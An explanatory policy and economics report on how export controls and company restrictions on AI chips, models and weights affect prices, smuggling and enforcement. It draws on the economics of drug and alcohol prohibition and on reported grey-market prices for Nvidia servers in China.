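# What bans on frontier AI models, weights and chips do to supply, risk and enforcement

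## What exactly is being restricted?

Governments and companies limit who may use the strongest AI models, who may hold their weights (the files that make the models run), and who may buy the chips that build and serve them. The United States has led since 2022 with chip export controls aimed mainly at China. AI companies also refuse some customers under their own terms, and the Chinese government has rejected at least one chip that an American company designed for China. Most of what economists know about banning a good that people want comes from drugs and alcohol. How much of it applies here depends on the good, and models, weights and chips behave quite differently.

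### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary today.

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software predicts the next piece of a text, measures how wrong the prediction was, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The finished weights are stored as a file. With a trillion weights at one byte each, the file is about one terabyte, small enough for a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file, the right software and enough chips can run the model.

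Compute means those chips and the processing time on them. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates that market. GPUs suit AI because its core computation is multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many of those multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Because chips differ in computing power, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would supply the same compute.

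A user can get access to a model in three ways. Most people use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, and send it requests without ever holding the weights. Others download the published weights of an open-weight model and run it on chips they own or rent. The third way is to train a model, which at the frontier takes far more compute than running one. Distillation reduces the work of training by using the outputs of an existing model to teach a new one some of its abilities.

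Every way of using a frontier model requires chips, but the user doesn't have to own them. Models, weights and chips are therefore partial substitutes. A firm that cannot buy chips may rent time on them or pay for a hosted model, and a firm that loses its account with a provider may download open weights.

### Four properties that set the goods apart

A good is rival if one person having it prevents another from having it, as with a loaf of bread but not a recipe. What a ban can do depends largely on whether the good is rival, how much one more unit costs, whether the supplier can take it back, and what physical trace it leaves.

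| | Chips | Access to a hosted model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the good rival? | Yes | Only when the provider runs short of capacity | No |
| What does one more unit cost? | A lot: factory capacity, memory, packaging | Little: some chip time and electricity | Almost nothing: a file copy |
| Can the supplier withdraw it after sale? | Not with today's chips | Yes, by closing the account | No |
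| Does it leave a physical trace? | Yes: freight, power draw, heat | Hardly any at the user's end, though the provider has records | None from copying; running the model at scale takes chips |

Chips are the easiest of the three to police, which is the usual argument for controlling them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and trained models: it is detectable, because training needs power-hungry physical facilities; excludable, because a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer; and quantifiable, because operations per second can be counted. But trained models are excludable too, as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own machines. Once the weights get out, the developer can no longer control who uses the model.

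Detectability has limits too. Ansari's example, the language model BLOOM, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, a steady draw of 150 kilowatts. A meter can detect that, and infrared imaging can find an undeclared data centre by its heat. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and a few unplugged servers in a warehouse draw no power.

For now, a seller loses physical control of a chip once it ships. Engineers have proposed locks that would stop a chip from working without a valid licence. Ansari cites an estimate that the locks would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. Governments can still withdraw permission. Under a US rule of November 2026, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to the National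 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Rented compute falls between two columns of the table. The chip is as rival and costly as ever, but the customer holds only an account, which the data centre can close.

### Who restricts, and how far

Governments act mainly through export controls, which require a licence to supply certain countries or persons with goods, technology or access to them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the US statute covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. A resale between two firms in the same Chinese city can therefore break American law even if it is legal in China. The US government has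 concentrated on chips, though a June 2026 order dealt with two models from the US developer Anthropic.

A company restricts access by contract. It can decline customers from certain countries, ask for identity checks (proof of who the customer is and who owns it) and close the accounts of people who break its terms. Breaking those terms is not in itself a crime, so the usual penalty is losing the account.

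The buyer's own government can also restrict sales. In 2025, after the United States had approved Nvidia's H20 chip for China, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Yet Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, and in September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced that Nvidia had violated them.

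Restrictions also differ in how much they forbid. A total ban would apply to everybody, as the US ban on selling alcohol for drinking did in 1920. A ban by country or nationality applies only to certain buyers. For chips, a buyer's nationality is that of its parent company. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies even outside China (summarised by Mondaq in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). In a limited release, a developer offers a model only to customers it has chosen.

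A licence requirement can be nearly as strict as a ban or quite loose, depending on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse by default, which some lawyers cited by the Congressional Research Service describe as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, they may approve a sale with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, the buyer must check the identity of its own remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment.

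### Selective denial

Nearly all of these measures prevent some buyers from getting a good that others can lawfully buy. When the November 2026 rule came out, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". American data centres and customers in many other countries can still buy them. American chipmakers have also won approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to congressional records that The Korea Times described in *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The chips may not all have been delivered, but a general prohibition would not have allowed the sales to be approved.

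This changes the comparison with drugs and alcohol. Bootleggers and heroin producers have to make their goods in hiding, often on a small scale, and the price has to cover that. Smuggled chips come from the same production line as everyone else's, and the smuggler's extra costs begin when they leave the lawful channel. Researchers can also compare the smuggled price with a lawful market price, which researchers on illegal drugs mostly lack. Possession proves little, since a crate of GPUs in a Malaysian port may be lawful freight, so the authorities have to show where it is going.

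The contrast is one of degree. During Prohibition, a good deal of whisky sold lawfully in Canada was smuggled into the United States. But Americans could also distil spirits at home, whereas nobody makes advanced chips at home. Smuggled chips are probably more like cigarettes smuggled from a low-tax state to a high-tax one, or prescription painkillers diverted from pharmacies, than like moonshine or heroin.

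Denying access to selected buyers works less well for weights. A developer can control who receives the file only until one recipient publishes it. After that, restricted buyers can download the same copy as everyone else.

### The American chip rules since 2022

The controls on chips forbid a grade of product, so they need a way to measure grade. The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues give as

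TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

Here MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. A chip that does 500 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000.

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept its processors nearly the same, slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the chips in China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 revision covered those chips too, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. The January 2026 rule made chips eligible for case-by-case review if they score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed.

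Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how much chip performance a restricted buyer loses under these limits. Nvidia's B300, the top chip in their comparison, was 23.6 times as powerful as the best exportable chip under the 2025 criteria, and 3.54 times as powerful once the H200 became available. These figures compare peak scores for single chips and assume that the controls hold. A buyer with money and electricity can make up part of the difference by using more chips.

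The aim has been steadier than the thresholds. In announcing revisions to the 2023 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, described their purpose as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The Korea Times dates the first curbs on Nvidia's high-end chips to August 2022, shortly before the first full rule. The main steps since then are these:

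- **7 October 2022:** the Bureau requires licences to export the strongest AI chips to China.
- **17 October 2023:** it extends the controls to the A800 and H800 and to more destinations, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.
- **December 2024:** it adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 more Chinese entities.
- **January 2025:** the AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing in three tiers of countries and a control on some model weights.
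- **May 2025:** the Bureau announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule; by then it also requires a licence for the H20.
- **August 2025:** it approves the H20 and AMD's MI308 for China, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- **January 2026:** H200-class chips for China move to case-by-case review, and a 25% import tariff applies to those passing through the United States on the way.
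- **31 May 2026:** guidance confirms that the rules cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
- **19 November 2026:** a new rule covers chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend towards wider control, "albeit in fits and starts". The H20 went from lawful to restricted to lawful on payment within a single year. Such changes make the effects of controls harder to measure, because prices a few months apart may reflect different rules.

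### Three claims from the study of prohibition

The first claim is that bans raise suppliers' margins. A supplier's margin is what the seller keeps after all costs, including the expected cost of seizure and punishment. It differs from the mark-up, which is the gap between what a restricted buyer pays and the ordinary price elsewhere. A smuggler may charge double the ordinary price and keep very little after costs, while the lawful manufacturer may gain nothing from the mark-up, or lose a market.

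Another claim is that bans shift risk onto users. Someone who buys outside the lawful channel may have no warranty or legal recourse, and may be unable to tell whether the goods are what the seller promised. Access to a hosted model may also stop without warning.

Bans are also thought to invite evasion. Some of this is grey-market trade, which is resale against the maker's terms or through unauthorised channels, whether or not local law forbids it. Some is black-market trade, which breaks the law of at least one country it passes through. People evade chip bans by moving or renting scarce chips, and bans on hosted models by borrowing or buying someone else's account. To evade a ban on weights, they may need only one copy.

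## What does economics predict when a wanted good is banned?

Economists usually treat a ban as a cost that the state imposes on sellers. Those who keep selling have to hide what they do, lose some of their stock to the authorities, and risk punishment. They pass these costs on to buyers through higher prices. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out the standard version of this model, using drugs as their example. The model builds on an idea from "Risks and Prices", a 1986 article by the drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, who argued that drug dealers are in business to make money and want extra pay for danger, much as miners and deep-sea divers do. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, restated and revised this idea.

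### The price of a smuggled server

Take a smuggler who buys a server at its ordinary price, c, and spends A on concealing the deal. With probability s the server gets through, and the smuggler sells it for P. Otherwise the authorities confiscate it and impose a penalty worth F. The smuggler's expected profit on each attempt is

sP − (c + A) − (1 − s)F

If this is above zero, more people take up smuggling and their competition pushes the price down. If it is below zero, some smugglers quit and the price rises. The price settles where expected profit is zero, which gives

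P = (c + A)/s + F(1 − s)/s

Becker and colleagues write the same equation in terms of the chance of getting caught, 1 − s. The first term is the cost of the goods, including those lost on the way. If the authorities seize a third of shipments, for instance, smugglers must send 1.5 units for every one that arrives. The second term spreads the penalties over the units that arrive.

Here is an example with invented inputs. The server costs $500,000, concealment costs $50,000, and the penalty is worth $500,000.

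| What the buyer pays for | 9 in 10 get through (s = 0.9) | 7 in 10 get through (s = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| The server itself | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Concealing it | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Replacing seized servers and the concealment spent on them | $61,000 | $236,000 |
| Penalties | $56,000 | $214,000 |
| Price | about $667,000 | $1,000,000 |

Tripling the seizure rate therefore raises the price by half. Slightly more than half of the increase pays for replacing lost servers, which are expensive to lose even before any penalty. Replacement is a small cost for drugs, because cocaine and heroin can be replaced for as little as 1% of the retail price in the producing country, according to Caulkins and Reuter, and usually for no more than 20% at the border of the country where people use them.

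The example holds A fixed, but in the full model sellers choose it, spending on concealment until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. When the authorities search harder, smugglers can hide better in response, so the price would probably end up somewhat below $1,000,000.

### What happens to total spending

A higher price reduces the quantity people buy, but it can raise or lower the amount they spend. The direction depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in quantity for each one per cent change in price. Suppose buyers buy 100 servers at $667,000 each, about $67 million in all, and the price then rises to $1,000,000.

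- At a constant elasticity of −0.5, they buy about 82 servers and spend $82 million, which is 22% more than before.
- At a constant elasticity of −1.5, they buy about 54 servers and spend $54 million, which is 18% less.

Under free entry, sellers as a group make no profit, so all the money buyers spend goes into supplying the good. Becker and colleagues conclude from this that if demand is inelastic (an elasticity between 0 and −1), tougher enforcement reduces consumption but draws more money and effort into smuggling. It can even increase the manufacturer's sales. In the example with an elasticity of −0.5, smugglers buy about 111 servers to deliver 100 before enforcement gets tougher, and about 117 to deliver 82 afterwards.

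For illegal drugs, Becker and colleagues use an elasticity of −0.5 as their central estimate, but warn that no estimate is reliable because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce. Demand also tends to become more elastic as people have time to adjust. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of opium in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 that found an elasticity of −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. At those elasticities, tougher enforcement would increase spending at first and reduce it later. Chip buyers may behave similarly, because a firm halfway through a training run has few alternatives this month but will have more next year.

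Becker and colleagues find that, with an elasticity of −0.5, a war on drugs benefits society only if the harm that drug use does to others is more than twice its value to users. This holds even if policing is free, because they count sellers' extra costs as a loss to society. A government that denies chips to a rival country may see those costs differently, since the rival's firms bear most of them.

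They also argue that a tax can reduce consumption at lower cost. A tax of $500,000 on each server would produce the same million-dollar price, but the treasury would collect the extra money that under a ban goes on concealment and lost goods. The state would still have to police tax evasion, but with few people evading, that should cost less than policing a whole illegal trade. The US government's 15% share of the proceeds from H20 sales to China works somewhat like such a tax. But a tax still lets the buyers who will pay the most get the good, which is a poor result if the government wants to keep it from a particular user, such as a foreign army.

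### Why a high mark-up need not mean a high margin

At $1,000,000, the smuggler in the example charges double the ordinary price, but under free entry smuggling is no more profitable on average than before. A smuggler whose server gets through makes $450,000, compared with about $117,000 when the authorities seized only one in ten. A smuggler whose server is seized loses $1,050,000, counting the server, the concealment and the penalty. Over ten attempts, the gains from the seven that succeed equal the losses from the three that fail.

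The mark-up has risen from a third to 100%, while the supplier margin has stayed at zero. The gap between winners and losers has widened. Becker and colleagues argue that harsher punishment generally raises the earnings of sellers who escape it, because the market price now includes the penalties of those who don't. Profit estimates based only on successful deals will therefore be too high.

Some sellers do earn a true profit. Suppose the typical smuggler gets 70% of servers through, so that the price is $1,000,000, while one smuggler has a reliable route and gets 90% through. That smuggler's expected profit is

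0.9 × $1,000,000 − $550,000 − 0.1 × $500,000 = $300,000

per attempt. The advantage might come from skill, or from an official who looks the other way. In the second case the official can charge up to $300,000 per server for the favour, and much of the profit may end up there.

The price of a banned good depends on the costs of its marginal sellers, those who would quit if their costs rose any further. Becker and colleagues conclude that arresting these sellers raises the price, whereas action against the best-placed sellers mainly takes away their profits. They add that treating big suppliers lightly can be an efficient way to reduce consumption, even if it looks like corruption or is corruption.

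A single supplier, or a cartel that keeps newcomers out, can also profit by charging more than the zero-profit price. Becker and colleagues doubt that anyone holds such a monopoly in drugs, because demand seems so inelastic. At an elasticity of −0.5, a monopolist could take in more money by selling less at a higher price, and would keep raising the price until demand became elastic. Caulkins and Reuter likewise report that researchers now widely accept that drug markets are competitive. A smaller trade that depends on a few well-connected brokers might be less competitive.

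### Alcohol under Prohibition

Prohibition in the United States lasted from 1920 to 1933. Official sales figures stopped with the legal trade, so economists have had to infer how much people drank. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. They estimate that drinking was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban.

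That last finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban alone held drinking down, because drinking should then have jumped when the ban was lifted. The initial fall is also difficult to interpret. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* points out that consumption per head had been declining since 1910 and reached its lowest point in the depression of 1921, when people had less money for drink. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that opposes prohibition, but its objection about the timing is fair. The paper also cites an estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that Americans bought perhaps 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14.

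Other estimates of the lasting effect are small too. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease associated with heavy drinking, across states with different laws. They found that national Prohibition reduced these death rates by about 10 to 20% and that the states' own bans had hardly any effect. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

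Miron offers three possible reasons. Demand may have been inelastic, though many earlier studies had found otherwise. The ban may have made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden. Or the ban may never have raised prices much, since illegal sellers could cheaply avoid taxes and regulations. He finds some support for this last explanation in the data. In the formula, s may have been high and A low for much of the period.

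All these studies rely on indirect measures of drinking. Deaths also depend on how toxic the liquor is, and arrests for drunkenness depend partly on police decisions. The evidence therefore shows more clearly that a lot of drinking continued despite the ban than how much the ban reduced it.

### Cocaine and heroin

The usual evidence that bans raise drug prices has been the gap between farm and street prices. In the late 1990s, the coca leaf for a gram of cocaine cost around 50 cents in Peru, and the gram sold for $122 in the United States, about 262 times as much. For heroin the ratio was 844. In *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*, Miron calculated the same ratio for legal goods sold in Boston and found 3 to 3.5 for ground coffee, 126 to 148 for an espresso and 556 for beer in a bar. So transport, rent and retailing can multiply a farm price many times without a ban. If legal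 drugs were sold in small, processed servings, as espresso is, this comparison would imply that cocaine cost about twice its legal price and heroin about six times.

He also compared street prices with what licensed companies charged for medical and research supplies. Street cocaine cost about as much as pharmaceutical cocaine, but only one American company made bulk cocaine legally, and European makers charged 13 to 22% of what it charged. After correcting for this, he estimates that street cocaine cost four times its competitive legal price. For heroin he estimates 19 times, though this relies on two rough corrections, and a calculation from the price of morphine gives 13. Overall, he estimates that street prices were 2 to 4 times the competitive legal price for cocaine and 6 to 19 times for heroin. Earlier researchers had suggested 10 to 40 times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin.

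Part of the difference comes from costs that illegal sellers avoid. Miron estimates that taxes, regulation and advertising make up about half the price of ordinary legal goods. A chip smuggler saves much less this way, because the chip's legal price already includes most of the maker's costs.

Caulkins and Reuter give illegality a larger role. They estimate that in 1990 the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1% of the retail cost of cocaine and importing it another 12%. Drug and asset seizures accounted for 8 to 11%, compensation for the risk of prison for 24%, and compensation for the risk of injury or death for 33%. Sending a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami by courier would have cost less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 between the two cities.

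On this estimate, more than half of the retail price was compensation for danger, and most of that danger came from other criminals. The figure for violence comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when drug markets there were unusually violent, so it may not hold elsewhere. Applying drug mark-ups to chips calls for care because the chip trade is far less violent and its deals are larger. Caulkins and Reuter explain that a street dealer who sells half a kilogram a year has to earn enough from that amount to compensate for the whole risk of prison, while a smuggler spreads the risk over hundreds of kilograms. A shipment of servers is valuable enough that a modest percentage mark-up can compensate for a good deal of risk.

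Both accounts agree that prohibition raises prices. The evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further is much weaker. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, and yet the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, was only a quarter as high. They consider several explanations:

- Early in the 1980s the market grew faster than the policing. If sales grow tenfold and enforcement fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half, so s goes up in spite of the extra arrests.
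- Traffickers learned. They changed routes, and larger networks gave buyers more sellers to choose from.
- Violence among dealers probably declined as they grew older, and with it the extra pay for physical risk.
- People misjudge small chances and distant punishments, and dealers may take years to notice that sentences have become longer.

Enforcement may still have had some effect. Caulkins and Reuter cite an estimate by Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt that cocaine prices would have fallen further without the tougher policy. But Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the available studies and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, even at the level of the trade that the authorities target. They warn that the studies are few and have serious measurement problems.

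Sudden disruptions have had clearer effects. During the Australian heroin shortage of 2001, the price of a pure gram rose from $750 to $2,250 and overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. Researchers still disagree about whether the police caused the shortage. In the American cocaine shortage of 1989–90, prices were 50 to 100% higher at the peak, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. Caulkins and Reuter also suspect that enforcement works better against young markets, where only a few people know the trade and each arrest removes a larger share of supply. They concede that there is almost no direct evidence for this, because it is hard to measure a market that never formed.

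### The iron law of prohibition

A ban may also change which version of a good people sell. In the 1980s Richard Cowan, a campaigner against the drug laws, proposed an "iron law of prohibition", which holds that stricter enforcement leads to stronger drugs. The economist Mark Thornton later developed the idea. Their standard example is the shift from beer to spirits under Prohibition.

The reason is that the cost of hiding a good depends on its bulk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crate of beer costs $20, a crate of whisky costs $200, and hiding either one adds $100. Beer then costs $120, six times its old price, while whisky costs $300, one and a half times its old price. Whisky used to cost ten times as much as beer and now costs only two and a half times as much, so both smugglers and drinkers have a reason to switch to whisky. Caulkins and Reuter mention Kleiman's similar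 suggestion that seizures of bulky marijuana may have led smugglers to move into cocaine.

"Law" is too strong a word for this, however. The effect depends on a cost that is the same for every crate, whether it holds beer or whisky. In the price formula, a lower s multiplies the cost of both drinks by the same factor, which leaves their relative price unchanged. A penalty that rises with strength would favour beer. The effect also depends on tougher enforcement raising sellers' costs, and there is little evidence that it does so in established drug markets. Drugs can also become stronger for other reasons, such as better production methods or a change in taste.

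The iron law can hold even when drugs get weaker during a shortage, because it is mainly about what smugglers choose to carry. Caulkins and Reuter report that when supply is tight, a drug's effective price usually rises through lower purity, because sellers dilute what they have. Dealers do this close to the customer, so a smuggler might well bring in a more concentrated drug that reaches the user weaker than before.

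The iron law of prohibition would predict that chip smugglers prefer the most powerful processors, since a crate of old ones is just as hard to hide. But such a preference would be weak evidence for the law, because buyers can get many weaker chips legally and have no need to smuggle them.

### When the model applies

The formula is only as good as its assumptions, and several of them are doubtful for the goods in question here.

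- **Each unit costs something to supply.** The model treats every sale as a fresh purchase and a fresh risk. This suits chips but not model weights, which copy almost for free.
- **Smugglers can buy as much as they want at the ordinary price.** If chips are scarce everywhere, c itself rises, and part of what looks like the effect of a ban is an ordinary shortage.
- **Newcomers can enter on similar terms.** Where smuggling takes rare contacts or a great deal of capital, the price can stay above the zero-profit level for a long time.
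- **The penalty reaches the seller.** Becker and colleagues note that some offenders cannot pay large fines. A shell company with no assets has little to lose, so F may be much smaller in practice than it is in the statute.
- **Demand stays where it was.** A ban can make a good more attractive, or lead buyers to look for substitutes. With chips the buyer's own government may also step in, as China's did over the H20.
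- **The market has time to settle.** The formula gives a price for stable conditions. When the rules on a chip change twice in a year, sellers may still be pricing for the old risk, or holding stock in the hope that the next rule will suit them better.

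## Who gains when banned chips rise in price?

In late 2025 a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from China, cost about 4 million yuan there. By December 2026 resellers were asking for about 22 million yuan. It is harder to find out who keeps the extra money, because smugglers don't publish accounts. American enforcement pushed prices up, but so did China's own limits on imports and the rapid growth of its AI companies.

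### Prices in China and the United States

Nearly all the figures come from traders who spoke to journalists. Four industry sources gave Reuters the prices for late 2025 and April 2026, in a report carried by The Standard (2026). Chip traders gave the Financial Times the June price, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. A Washington Post correspondent asked sellers in a Shenzhen electronics market about prices in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Three resellers gave the South China Morning Post the December price, which is relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

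| Date | B300 server in China | US price in the same report | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4m yuan ($570,000) | about $500,000 | about 14% |
| April 2026 | about 7m yuan ($1m) | about $550,000 | about 80% |
| June 2026 | over 8m yuan ($1.1m) | about $400,000 | about 175% |
| November 2026 | $3m to $3.4m | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400 to 580% |
| December 2026 | about 22m yuan ($3m) | $770,000 to $1.2m | 150 to 290% |

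The mark-up depends on which American price is used. In June it was 175% over an American price of $400,000, but only 100% over the $550,000 that Reuters' sources had given in April. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, gives the lower price for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand system, while the higher price is for B300 servers in general, which other manufacturers also build. Memory, storage, networking and support can differ between them, and memory became more expensive during 2026. These are likely reasons for the gap, but none of the reports explains it. The mark-up also appears to fall between November and December because the earlier report used an analyst's estimate of the American price and the later one used third-party listings.

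Asking prices may also be higher than what people actually pay. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) warns that a quote for a server does not confirm a sale. It cites a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two cards with the H200, an older Nvidia chip, at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan, while sellers were quoting more than 6 million for an eight-chip H200 server. The server's other components would explain part of the difference. Some online offers may not be genuine. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports warnings from people in the trade that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers.

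### Three causes at once

The American crackdown on smuggling affects chips that have no lawful route into China. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, and authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. If the crackdown was the main cause of the price rise, the price of a B300 server in China should have jumped after March, fewer servers should have reached Chinese buyers, and the American price should have changed little. Reuters' sources described a sharp rise once the grey market came under pressure, but they said prices had been climbing since early in the year.

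China's customs freeze applies to chips that the United States has approved. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A month later the Chinese government told its technology companies to pause their purchases, and it then limited them to "special circumstances", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. It wants them to buy Chinese processors. A freeze of this kind should raise the price of an H200 inside China while unsold chips pile up outside, and both things happened:

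- **December 2025:** Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for eight H200s, some 15% less than the grey-market price, as ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* relays from Reuters.
- **January 2026:** customs officers were holding H200s at the border, and black-market servers cost 50% more than Nvidia's official price in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026).
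- **End of October 2026:** the quote was above 6 million yuan, four times the planned official price. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

The Hong Kong stockpile is strong evidence that the freeze mattered, because the United States had already agreed to those sales. The evidence for the early months is weaker, because a US official said in February that, as far as he knew, his department had not yet approved any H200 sales, and the two governments were still arguing over the conditions in April. The freeze also has exceptions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China began to admit limited numbers in August, but that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

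Demand was also rising. Three Chinese model developers reported that use of their models in February and March, measured by the amount of text processed, was up to six or seven times its December level. Growing demand should raise the price of anything that can run a model, including Chinese chips, and increase the number of chips sold. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR did rise by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But a worldwide boom can explain only a small part of the increase in the Chinese price of B300s, which rose by 75% between late 2025 and April, while the American price rose by 10%.

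Prices alone are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed, because less supply and more demand both raise them. Sales volumes would help separate the two, since less supply lowers the quantity sold and more demand raises it, but nobody has reliable monthly figures. The causes also affect each other. Companies that could not import H200s looked for B300s instead, so China's freeze probably raised the price of B300s even though it did not cover them.

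The November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies allows a rough test of how restrictions affect rents, because it affected Chinese customers but not American ones. From mid-November, B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10%, according to one reseller. In the United States the hourly rent fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19, and some sellers in South-East Asia offered discounts. A change in worldwide demand would have moved rents in the same direction everywhere, so these differences suggest that the restriction raised rents in China. The evidence covers only a few weeks, though, and some rental indices had not fallen.

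However, the new rule cannot explain the biggest price jump, because sellers were already asking more than 20 million yuan at the end of October for servers with Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300. Traders may have expected tighter rules and held on to their stock, but the reports do not establish this.

### Old chips rose too

Prices for older chips have also risen sharply. Servers built on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026, while the price of the B300 doubled. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Some buyers modified gaming processors to run AI models.

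Buyers who could not get or afford a B300 server probably bid up the price of whatever else would do the job, including A100 servers. Higher smuggling costs or more frequent seizures would explain the price rises less well. If smuggling had come to cost a fixed sum more per server, both prices would have gone up by the same number of yuan, but the B300 went up by about ten times as much as the A100. More frequent seizures would have raised both prices by about the same percentage, but the A100 rose by a larger percentage. Many A100s were already in China, so their owners did not have to smuggle anything to benefit.

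Scarcity therefore does not drive trade only towards the most powerful product. This does not refute the iron law of prohibition, because prices inside China are not evidence of what smugglers choose to carry. Smugglers may well prefer to carry B300s while their customers settle for much less powerful chips. In December a reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that he had long been out of B300 servers and could offer nothing better than the H200, H100 and A100.

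### Smugglers and brokers

In mid-2025 a seller could make more than $100,000 on a server with eight B200 chips, the B300's predecessor, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025). A B300 server cost about $450,000 more in China than in the United States in April 2026, and roughly $2.5 million more in November. Several intermediaries may share these gross gains, which also have to cover freight, bribes, lost goods and the risk of prison.

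The price formula gives some idea of how large those costs would have to be. With the earlier example's inputs, including a penalty worth $500,000, a smuggler selling at $3 million would break even only if the authorities seized seven servers in ten. If prison makes the penalty worth $5 million, the smuggler would break even at three in ten. Nobody knows the true figures, so a higher margin for smugglers is an inference. The margin is probably largest for anyone who bought stock before the price jumped, since a server bought for 8 million yuan in June could sell for 20 million in October without any new risk at the border.

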